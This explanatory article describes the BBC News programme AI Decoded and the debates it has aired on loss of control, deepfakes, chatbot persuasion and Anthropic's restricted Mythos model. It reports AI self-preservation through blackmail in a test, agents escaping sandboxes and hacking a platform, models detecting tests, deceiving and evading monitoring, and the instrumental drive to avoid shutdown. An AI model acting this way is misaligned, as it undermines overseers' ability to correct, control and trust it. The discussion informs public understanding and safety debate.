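# AI Decoded, the BBC News programme on artificial intelligence

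## The programme, its people and its format

AI Decoded is a half-hour television programme about artificial intelligence (AI) on the BBC News channel, which has viewers in Britain and abroad. BBC News makes the programme, and Christian Fraser, one of the channel's chief presenters, usually hosts it. A studio panel of regulars and guests discusses recent AI news for people without technical training. The programme had begun by late 2023 as a segment of The Context, a weekday current affairs programme on BBC News that Fraser also presents, and has had its own slot since April 2025.

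The discussions rely on a few terms. A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language; the chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, though there is no agreed test for either.

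Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. Loss of control could lead to such harm, but it could also do only limited damage. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that passes for a real one. One proposed defence against deepfakes is provenance, a verifiable record of where and how a piece of media was made. The EU AI Act is a 2024 European Union law that sets duties according to how risky an AI system or use is.

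### From segment to programme

The BBC launched The Context in January 2017 as 100 Days, to follow the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. It now runs for two hours on weekday evenings and consists largely of panel discussion of British, American and international politics. The AI segment, which aired on Thursdays, had much the same format. It lasted 12 to 14 minutes in December 2023 and about 26 minutes by September 2024.

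The first separate edition of AI Decoded followed on 27 April 2025, five weeks after the BBC ended Click, its technology show since 2000. Click's replacement was Tech Now, a general technology programme that started on 29 March 2025.

The discussions did not get longer when the programme left The Context. TheTVDB's *AI Decoded* (2025), an entry in an online television database, lists the first separate editions at 24 minutes, and the *AI Decoded* page of the listings site Beebs lists those of autumn 2025 at 26 minutes. The slot did change. The first two editions aired on Sundays and nearly all the later ones on Saturdays, with repeats at scattered hours. BBC News scheduled the edition of 13 June 2026 for Saturday at 13:30, with repeats on Sunday at 02:30 and 22:30, and TV Guide's *AI Decoded* lists a repeat at 01:30 on Thursday 2 July. These hours suit a channel with viewers overseas, since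 02:30 in London is 21:30 the previous evening in New York.

The programme runs almost weekly in season but takes long breaks. TheTVDB lists 13 editions on the 14 Saturdays from 20 September to 20 December 2025 and none between 5 July and 20 September, although some of the gaps may be missing database entries rather than breaks in the schedule. AI Decoded returned to YouTube in November 2025. This helps anyone looking up what a guest said, because iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, keeps an edition for only about a month.

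It is unclear whether the programme is still running. Another online database lists 38 episodes of *AI Decoded* up to 1 August 2026 and classes it as a returning series. The programme may have taken a break in August, as it did in 2025, but the 2025 break ended in September, and the database lists no episodes from autumn 2026.

### The regulars

Fraser reported for the BBC from Nairobi, Rome, Cairo and Paris before he moved to the studio. On AI Decoded, he steers the conversation and asks the questions a general viewer would ask.

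Stephanie Hare, a researcher and broadcaster, wrote *Technology Is Not Neutral*, a book on the ethics of technology. She began as a panellist and later became co-host. The change was under way by 7 June 2025, when BBC News' *AI Decoded* (2025) covered education. Hare made that edition's filmed report, then joined the panel and questioned the other guests. The presenter introduced her as a regular contributor and, about 15 minutes later, thanked her as a regular co-presenter.

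Priya Lakhani founded and heads Century Tech, a company that sells AI-based learning software to schools. She knows the technology from running a business and has a commercial interest in its success. Marc Cieslak, the BBC's AI correspondent and a former Click reporter, supplies filmed reports from laboratories and companies. Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, covers American politics and national security from Washington.

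None of the five is an AI researcher, so the programme depends on its guests for technical judgement about what AI systems can do now or might do in a few years. The choice of guest therefore largely determines which view of the technology viewers hear in a given week. Guests have included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy.

Fraser does not present every edition. A stand-in took the chair on 7 June 2025 and never gave a name on air.

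### How an edition is built

AI Decoded was at first a press review. Fraser and the panel went through several headlines about AI in 12 to 14 minutes, which left little time for each. The alarming stories tended to come first and the hopeful ones last. One edition in December 2023 ended with an exchange about which AI stories were exciting and which were terrifying.

As a separate programme, it covers one theme per edition. In the education edition, for example, the presenter gave about a minute of general news and then read out three press stories on AI in schools and universities, from the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, The Guardian and Bloomberg. This segment was a remnant of the old press review, now limited to the theme. Hare's film followed and ran for about six minutes, mostly showing demonstrations at an education technology fair in London. The panel then talked for about 15 minutes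 in three rounds, on a product from the film, students who cheat with AI (the Bloomberg story) and Estonia's plan to give its students AI accounts (the Guardian story). The presenter signed off at about 16:55, five minutes before the next news bulletin.

The edition partly followed the old running order. The presenter's opening list put Estonia ahead of Bloomberg's warning of a crisis in universities, but the panel discussed cheating first and Estonia second. Hare made the last substantial comment, about children's natural appetite for learning. The film, the longest cheerful stretch of the edition, fits the pattern less well because it came near the start.

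With four panellists in 15 minutes, each has less than four minutes to speak. On 7 June the presenter turned to Hare for a question with under a minute of the first round left, and Hare asked who would pay for such tools in a country that is closing libraries. The presenter returned to the point in the next round, and Hare got an answer of sorts. Two of the four panellists, Calum Worthy and Gary Shoefield, came from 2wai, the company behind the product in the film, so half the panel had something to sell. The sceptical remarks came from Hare and from Mairead Pratschke, a professor who advises on digital education.

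The programme covered 2wai again on 29 November 2025, in an edition on the company's app for making interactive digital copies of dead relatives. The coverage seems to have been warier this time, since TheTVDB's summary leaves open whether the invention is comforting or dystopian.

The programme's standard description still reflects both formats. TV Guide's version, from July 2026, describes a press review of "the most eye-catching stories" from the world of AI. The version on Beebs uses the phrase "deep dive", as did the stand-in presenter when opening the education edition. Even themed editions often take their subject from the news. The edition of 27 September 2025 covered an appeal for binding international limits on dangerous uses of AI, which more than 200 politicians and scientists had released at that month's United Nations General Assembly. Two weeks later the subject was Sora 2,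 OpenAI's new video-generation model.

### Aim and audience

In *Technology For Good?*, a page on his own website, Fraser (2024) observes that only a small minority of people work on or with AI. He writes that the programme aims "to break down some of those barriers" and to introduce the audience to new ways of using the technology, which is closer to public education than to investigation. The themes he lists include regulation, defence, health, climate, trade, generative AI and robotics. His stated aim does not include holding AI companies to account, although guests on the programme often argue for it.

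On the same page Fraser writes that millions of viewers watch the programme on YouTube. He gives no total, no period and no figure for television. The page has a 2024 copyright line, so the claim probably dates from when AI Decoded was still a segment of The Context. Fraser is also promoting his own programme. If he based the claim on YouTube's view counts, those counts do not show how many different people watched or whether they stayed to the end, and a few popular clips could account for most of the views.

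### Themes since April 2025

TheTVDB lists titles and short summaries for 25 editions from 27 April 2025 to 7 February 2026, and Beebs adds a 26th, from 13 June 2026. Each edition is sorted below under one theme, based on its title or, where the title is vague, its summary.

| Theme | Editions | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Business and rivalry between states | 5 | US-China Tech War; Is Google About to Destroy the Internet; Will the AI Boom Go Bust?; US China AI Chip War; The Great AI Gold Rush |
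| Work, education and new products | 5 | AI and the Future of Travel; AI and the Future of Work; AI and the Future of Education; AI and Robotics; OpenAI Releases Sora 2 |
| AGI, superintelligence and extinction | 4 | AI and Superintelligence; Will AGI Become a Reality; Is AI an Existential Risk?; Stephen Fry Meets Godfather of AI |
| Misuse, rights and rules | 4 | UN Urgent Call on AI Safety; Hackers Hijack AI Agents; AI v Copyright; AI Stole My Face |
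| Medicine and ageing | 3 | Does AI Make Doctors Better?; Can AI Crack the Code of Aging?; The AI Cancer Revolution |
| Drones and warfare | 2 | AI Drone Warfare; AI Drones of the Future |
| Love and grief | 2 | An AI App to Remember the Dead?; Falling in Love with AI |
| Machine understanding | 1 | Can AI Really Understand? |

The edition in the last row was the first of the separate programme, and its subject was the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program, however good its output, is not enough for understanding.

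Four of 26 editions are about AI that matches or exceeds humans, or the danger that it might wipe them out. Some of these classifications are debatable. The United Nations appeal could count as a fifth if read as a response to advanced AI, but TheTVDB's summary refers to dangerous uses, so it is classed here as misuse. TheTVDB dates two of the four to 5 July 2025 and the others to 18 October and 8 November. None of the ten known later titles is on these subjects. The programme has covered money more steadily, with editions on the AI boom, chips and the "gold rush" from November 2025 to June 2026.

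The sample covers about two-thirds of the 38 episodes in the larger count. Most of the missing titles probably date from after 7 February 2026, so the balance in the programme's second year could differ. Climate does not appear in any of the 26 titles, although Fraser names it among the themes already covered.

Titles are also a rough guide to what people say on air. In the education edition, Pratschke mentioned a news story from that week about Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. She said Claude had misbehaved "on a fairly grand scale". The presenter asked whether she meant hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Pratschke meant more than that, and spoke of "misaligned" models, whose behaviour conflicts with human values. She was probably thinking of Anthropic's disclosure in May 2025 that a version of Claude had used blackmail in a fictional test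 scenario to avoid being replaced. Nobody on the panel told viewers what Claude had done. Shoefield replied that 2wai controls its own content, and the presenter moved on to Hare's question about funding.

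## Could AI escape human control? The warnings and the replies

AI Decoded has returned several times to the fear that people could lose control of AI. The main arguments came from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Stephanie Hare gave the bluntest reply.

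### Yampolskiy's claim and Hare's answer

In February 2024, while AI Decoded was still a press review on The Context, the panel discussed Yampolskiy's claim that there is no evidence that people can control AI. He published a book that month, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and argued that developers should not build superintelligence until they can prove it safe.

Hare answered that people control AI all the time, which was a fair description of the systems then in use. Developers chose the training data, blocked some kinds of answer and could withdraw a model whenever they liked. But Yampolskiy is concerned about systems far more capable than the people who run them, and controlling weaker systems is little evidence that people could control those.

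Yampolskiy's claim also has a gap, because a lack of evidence that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. Nobody can settle the question by testing, since no superintelligence exists yet. The dispute is therefore partly about who bears the burden of proof. Yampolskiy puts it on the developers, much as regulators expect a drug company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

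Hare also asked why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns of disaster yet keeps building the technology. Altman had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A cynical answer is that such warnings advertise the product's power. AI companies usually answer that somebody will build it anyway, so careful people had better build it first, although each company that reasons this way adds to the race. Leahy offered another explanation in a July 2026 interview with the writer Robert Wright. He said that many engineers at the large AI companies have wanted to build superintelligence since childhood, even though they can see that doing it badly would be a mistake.

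Altman has continued to do both. In October 2025 he was more worried about AI accidentally persuading people than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. The following April, OpenAI published a 13-page plan for the arrival of superintelligence that included taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week. Altman named cyberattacks and biological weapons as the most immediate dangers, The Next Web (2026) reported. Both involve people misusing AI rather than the machine takeover that Yampolskiy and Leahy fear.

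The plan probably prompted a spring 2026 edition of AI Decoded, "Do robots need to pay tax?", which BBC News describes as a look at Altman's vision for an era of superintelligence. Judging by the title, the programme treated superintelligence as a tax issue.

### Leahy's argument from intelligence

Leahy made the fullest case on the programme in November 2024, in a conversation that also took in whether regulation holds back innovation. The panel discussed *The Compendium*, a long document on the risk of extinction from AGI that he and several colleagues had just published. His argument runs as follows:

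1. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems.
2. A brain three times larger separates humans from chimpanzees.
3. The more intelligent party decides the future.
4. Nobody knows how to control machines that are more intelligent than people.

If companies build such machines anyway, it follows that people will no longer decide their own future.

The definition in the first step leaves out consciousness and feeling. Leahy's argument therefore doesn't depend on the dispute over the Chinese room. It requires only that a machine can solve problems, which is possible without understanding anything in John Searle's sense.

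The figure in the second step is about right. A human brain is roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 400. But size alone cannot explain the human advantage, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. Much of the advantage came from language and from building on what earlier generations learned. The comparison still has some force, because large language models learn from the written record of those generations and could share the advantage.

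The third step is more open to challenge. Chimpanzees depend on human decisions about forests and hunting, and few of the people who make those decisions wish them harm. But within human societies, the cleverest people seldom rule. Power also depends on money, law, armies and numbers of people, and an AI system would start with none of these. A defender of Leahy can reply that people differ far less in intelligence than species do. That is plausible, but the step still rests largely on one example.

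The example also differs from AI because people design AI systems and can choose what to build, while chimpanzees did not design humans. Leahy replies that developers design less of an AI system than the word "design" suggests. He discussed the idea that AI is "grown, not written" in Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a podcast from the same month. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. Nobody writes those numbers or can fully understand what they do.

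Yoshua Bengio, who later appeared on AI Decoded, made a similar comparison on a World Economic Forum podcast, likening training an AI to raising a baby tiger that may grow up friendly or dangerous. The comparison supports the fourth step as Leahy words it, that nobody *knows how* to control such machines, but it does not show that nobody could learn how.

### Do machines need drives to be dangerous?

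One objection on air was that machines would have no reason to take over because they lack biological drives. Evolution gave people hunger, fear and a wish for status, which help to explain why people fight for power, but computers have no such history. Leahy replied that intelligence and drives are separate.

Philosophers call a version of this reply the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Under this thesis, a sufficiently clever machine would not automatically be kind. But it could also have no ambition at all, so the reply does not by itself show that there is any danger.

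Leahy's side needs a second idea to reach that conclusion. The idea, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for nearly any goal, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing others from changing the goal. Suppose a system's only aim is to win as many games of chess as possible. It cannot win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it has no fear of death.

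Whether this applies to real systems depends on how persistently they pursue goals. An agent that works for days on a task has more use for extra resources than a chatbot that answers a question and stops. Companies have moved towards agents since Leahy's appearance, so the objection about drives is weaker now.

In November 2025, during a discussion of drones, Leahy added that people can lose control without any villain. With drones, this might happen because a pilot who must approve each strike reacts more slowly than an enemy whose drones choose their own targets. Each side then has a reason to hand a little more of the decision to machines, which could end up running the war without any general deciding that they should. António Guterres, the United Nations (UN) Secretary-General, described a similar drift a year later when he told the Security Council that AI was driving greater autonomy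 across military functions, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

An incident in July 2026 fits Leahy's point even better. A swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI set out the details in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same month, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Neither case is close to the catastrophe Leahy predicts, but both are hard to reconcile with the claim that people control AI *all* the time.

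### The autumn 2025 editions

AI Decoded devoted whole editions to the subject on 18 October and 8 November 2025. Only the BBC's summaries of them are available, so the guests' on-air arguments are unknown.

Leahy was the guest on the 18 October episode, *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, which was billed as covering the unintended risks of unregulated AI "and also benefits". In part of the 26-minute programme, Marc Cieslak reported on a separate topic, AI that generates immersive worlds from a short written prompt, and spoke to developers at Google DeepMind and the start-up Odyssey.

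In the edition of 8 November, which the channel billed as a world exclusive, Christian Fraser and Hare interviewed Bengio and the actor and writer Stephen Fry. BBC's *Stephen Fry Meets Godfather of AI* (2025) lists nine broadcasts, four in November and five over the weekend after Christmas. The guests discussed their "shared concerns" about advanced AI, which may or may not align with human values, and whether people should become emotionally attached to chatbots. The summary names no sceptical guest, so any challenge must have come from the presenters.

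Two weeks earlier, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had released a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Both guests, Bengio and Fry, were among the first to sign, and the institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

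Their reasons differ more than the phrase "shared concerns" suggests. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported Fry's argument that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. But the usual definition covers only how capable a system is, so Fry was assuming the point in dispute, that people could not control it. Bengio treated control as an unsolved research problem, writing that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people.

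Explaining why he does not wait for certainty, Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly wrong, because he wants his children to have a future and a democracy to live in. But nobody can measure a 1 per cent chance of an event without precedent, and delay also does harm, for example in medicine. Still, Bengio drew the fairly modest conclusion that researchers should try several technical approaches at once because so much is at stake.

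### The call for red lines

The September 2025 edition on the UN General Assembly covered a more political response, a call for AI "red lines". These are things that no one may do with AI, or that no AI system may do, under any circumstances. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement.

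*Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the campaign's website, leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats but gives examples. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the site. Several of the examples concern dangerous uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. TheTVDB's *UN Urgent Call on AI Safety* (2025) mentions only dangerous uses, but other examples on the website concern how AI systems behave. One would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and another would ban any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

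Bengio, Fry, Yampolskiy and Conjecture, Leahy's company, all signed, so the programme's warnings about control have come largely from people who campaign together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, and Hare's question about Altman applies equally to him.

The organisers suggest that a treaty could rely on national regulators and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The shutdown rule would be the hardest to check, because an inspector would have to establish in advance that a powerful system would let people switch it off. According to Yampolskiy, nobody has shown how to do that.

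The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He wanted the framework ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be about a year after the campaign's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

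The campaign's plan for 2026 was less ambitious than its headline demand. The campaign sought a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers that would open negotiations by December. The organisers report six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than 20. The same six dangers, including loss of control, came up at every workshop, although this agreement may partly reflect who attended.

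Some of the campaign's language has reached governments and the UN. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, pressed for red lines and independent verification in September 2026, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). That month, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced AI, including loss of control. At the Barbados summit, Finland and Norway promoted a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

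The United States is the main obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The US had already voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI for much the same reason, after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In 2026 it did conclude a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Narrow agreements like this look more likely for now than a treaty with inspectors.

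### The 2047 figure

How much time governments and researchers have depends on when such systems arrive. The programme discussed this in two editions that TheTVDB dates to 5 July 2025. TheTVDB's *Will AGI Become a Reality* (2025) summarises a discussion of how long AGI will take to arrive. TheTVDB's *AI and Superintelligence* (2025) reports that some experts put the chance of superintelligence by 2047 at 50 per cent, while others expect it sooner or never.

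The date matches a well-known 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. If it came from there, the summary has changed its meaning. The survey asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A machine could pass that test by being slightly better than people at everything, whereas a superintelligence would be *far* better than the best of them. But "every task" includes physical work, which a superintelligence would not need to be able to do.

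The 2047 estimate is uncertain even as an answer to the question it was based on. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to fully take over every occupation, and the answers gave a 50 per cent chance only by 2116. The two milestones should arrive fairly close together, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that the wording of the question greatly affected the answers.

Estimates of when superintelligence itself might arrive are speculative and vary widely. The boldest, as Nolan reported in October 2025, put it in the late 2020s, while more cautious experts expect it much later or doubt that current technology can produce it. Bengio's written statement that month used a lower threshold, saying that the most advanced systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks "within just a few years". OpenAI's April 2026 plan describes superintelligence as approaching, but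 the company is trying to build it and has an interest in that view.

### Can control come first?

Someone could accept nearly all of Leahy's argument and still not share his alarm. The remaining disagreement is about whether researchers will learn to control systems more capable than people before companies build them.

The hopeful view is that AI improves in stages, so developers can find and correct faults in each generation and apply the lessons to the next. Controlling today's AI is then practice for controlling later systems. Hare's answer to Yampolskiy is most persuasive when read this way. The opposing view is that methods that work on weaker systems may fail without warning on stronger ones, and that a single failure could be too large to correct. Much therefore depends on whether tests reveal the faults in time.

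In 2026 the tests became harder to trust. In July, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the most advanced models can recognise when they are being tested and can deceive people, according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in use. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that these models are becoming harder to monitor. One reason is that they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that overseers have relied on reading.

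People found all this by looking for it while the systems were still limited enough to study, as the hopeful view says they should. It also leaves open whether control is possible in principle. But for control to come first, oversight would have to improve at least as fast as the models, and the institute's findings suggest that it isn't. The evidence from 2026 supports Leahy's statement that nobody knows how to control such machines better than it supports Hare's that people control AI all the time.

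## Misuse, fakes and company power: the case for rules

Stephanie Hare told viewers that people control AI all the time. If that is right, people are to blame when it does harm. Hare is the programme's most frequent advocate of the view that the dangers that matter are already here, that people and companies are responsible for them, and that lawmakers should act before they have a perfect law.

### The lesson of social media

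In December 2023 the panel discussed the EU AI Act. Negotiators settled its final terms on 8 December. One of the last disputes was over the large models behind chatbots. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. The European Parliament wanted binding duties and largely got them.

The argument on air for moving quickly was that governments had acted too late on social media. Facebook launched in 2004, but Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content and protecting children, became law only in October 2023. By then the platforms had billions of users and plenty of money to oppose rules. Researchers still disagreed about how much the platforms harmed children, so waiting for agreement on the evidence can delay rules for a very long time.

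The EU AI Act also shows a drawback of legislating early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the first draft had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add those rules late and in a hurry, but they already had a draft to amend, which few other governments had.

### Who answers for a chatbot?

A January 2024 edition discussed chatbots that imitate extremist groups. The subject probably came from Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who wrote that month that a chatbot posing as an Islamic State leader had tried to recruit him on the website Character.AI. Hall pointed out that only a person can commit a terrorism offence, so it was hard to say who was legally responsible for the chatbot's words.

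At least three parties could be held responsible for the character's replies, and each has an excuse. The user who created the character may have typed only a short description. The company that runs the website did not write the replies, and the developer of the underlying model supplied a general tool. Hare's principle that people are responsible rules out blaming the machine, but it does not establish which of the three is to blame.

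European law has since filled only part of the gap. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by faulty software will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive would be little help if a chatbot talked somebody into joining an extremist group, because the harm would then depend on that person's decision.

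### The election deepfakes edition

In September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, AI Decoded looked at political deepfakes and possible defences. It featured Microsoft's threat analysts, who track foreign influence campaigns. They had reported in August that nearly all the groups they followed had tried AI-made content, but that many had gone back to older methods, such as putting a trusted logo on false information. That September they also traced a video falsely accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run back to a Russian group, which had simply paid an actor to appear in it.

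One defence is a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI tool adds to everything it makes so that software can recognise it later. But cropping, compressing or redrawing an image can damage the pattern, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the watermark off. Propagandists can also choose a tool that never had one. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that an image is real.

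Provenance starts from genuine media instead. A camera calculates a short digital fingerprint of each photograph and signs it with a secret key. Editing software then adds a signed entry for every change. When the picture reaches a viewer, a program recalculates the fingerprint, which will not match the signed one if someone has altered the picture without recording the change.

This is harder to cheat than a watermark, but the record is easy to lose. Screenshots do not carry it, and many platforms remove it on upload. Most genuine photographs have no such record, so its absence does not show that a picture is fake. A valid signature shows only where a picture came from, so a genuine photograph can still carry a false caption. The BBC and Microsoft helped to found the main technical standard in 2021, which gave the broadcaster and its featured experts a shared interest in the idea.

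The third defence is detection, in which software looks for traces of AI in the image itself. The edition included a detector from Oxford that labelled a real photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi as fake. One mistake does not show how accurate the detector was overall, but even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both real and fake images, and one image in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 images, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so about five in six of its alarms would be false.

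False alarms from AI detectors also help people who want to deny real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport. If a detector had wrongly flagged the photograph of the crowd as fake, he could have cited the result.

Journalists can use a detector more safely than viewers can, because they can also ring the photographer, check the location and compare other pictures of the event. *Deepfake detection for journalism* (Bayliss, 2025) describes the detection tools the BBC is building for this purpose.

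### Hurricane Melissa and trust in institutions

The problem had moved beyond elections by November 2025, when the programme discussed fake videos of Hurricane Melissa, which had struck Jamaica on 28 October. One popular clip showed sharks in a swimming pool. Users of the social network X added a note to one version saying that AI had made both the footage and the voice, PBS reported. Odd-sounding speech used to show that such videos were fake, but newer tools produce realistic sound that matches the picture.

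Connor Leahy argued in that edition that trust depends on institutions rather than on detecting fakes. People have never been able to check most of what they read, so they rely on a newspaper or a weather service that has a reputation to lose. PBS similarly advised its readers to follow the Jamaican government and the US National Hurricane Center rather than strangers online. Relying on trusted sources requires no software and will still work when fakes are impossible to detect.

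But institutions have to deserve the trust. That same month, the BBC's director-general and head of news resigned after criticism of a Panorama documentary that had joined two distant parts of a Trump speech, so that he seemed to call directly for violence. A deepfake detector would have found nothing, since all the footage was real. A complete provenance record would at least have shown the cut. Leahy's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on detection alone, but a weaker reason to reject provenance, which helps outsiders check the institutions.

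### A chatbot that argues with conspiracy believers

AI can also correct false beliefs. The programme reported that when a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories, their belief fell by about 20 per cent and one in four became uncertain.

Both figures match the original paper, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in September 2024. They recruited 2,190 Americans, each of whom described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds with some participants and discussed something else with a control group. On a 100-point scale, belief fell about 17 points more in the first group than in the control group, and the effect had not faded two months later. About 27 per cent of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale (the meaning of "uncertain"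 here), and most participants still believed their theory, but less strongly.

Later experiments support the result and suggest that the arguments themselves persuade people, rather than a belief that computers are neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also works on people who think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* followed the original design with a different model and concluded that the chatbot persuaded people despite being recognisable as AI.

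In experiments released in January 2026, Costello and other researchers found that GPT-4o could also raise belief in a conspiracy theory when told to argue for it, by about as much as it could lower belief. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened the effect. Whether such a chatbot helps or harms depends largely on who writes its instructions, which is close to Hare's view of AI in general.

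### Anthropic and Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was too good at hacking. Hare wants the law to govern this kind of decision. Christian Fraser, Marc Cieslak and Priya Lakhani discussed the announcement with Scott Galloway, an American marketing professor and podcaster, in the edition *Is Anthropic the new Dr Frankenstein?* (2026).

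Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Both faults were real, since the programs' maintainers fixed them, though Anthropic did have an interest in making its product sound powerful.

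According to the edition's description, Anthropic thought the model "too dangerous to release". This is only partly right, because the company gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered free use of the model worth up to $100 million and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

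The general public waited nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Separate AI systems check for dangerous requests, and when they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way round these safeguards and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, only to vetted partners.

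According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took just 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in Windows. Companies often take days or weeks to install a security update, so attackers with such a model could strike long before many had installed it. This supports Anthropic's decision to give defenders a head start and explains why the strength of the safeguards matters so much.

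Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals at once, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

By November the arrangement had become routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is available to all users, and that organisations with a legitimate need in security or medical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The original decision therefore delayed release and attached conditions to it. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards.

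The episode gives Hare's side a good argument even if Anthropic chose well. The company decided how dangerous its model was, who could have it first and when the safeguards were strong enough. A less careful competitor could have decided otherwise. When the government did act, its abrupt order cut off ordinary customers along with everyone else. A law that set out the tests in advance would have been more predictable, although legislators could hardly have written tests for these skills a few years earlier.

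### Small firms and the 2008 crash

The main objection to such laws, which came up in the November 2024 edition with Leahy, is that they may burden small firms. A company the size of Google can pay a department of lawyers to deal with new rules, while a start-up with ten staff cannot, so rules aimed at the largest companies may protect them from competition. Some evidence comes from Europe's 2018 privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

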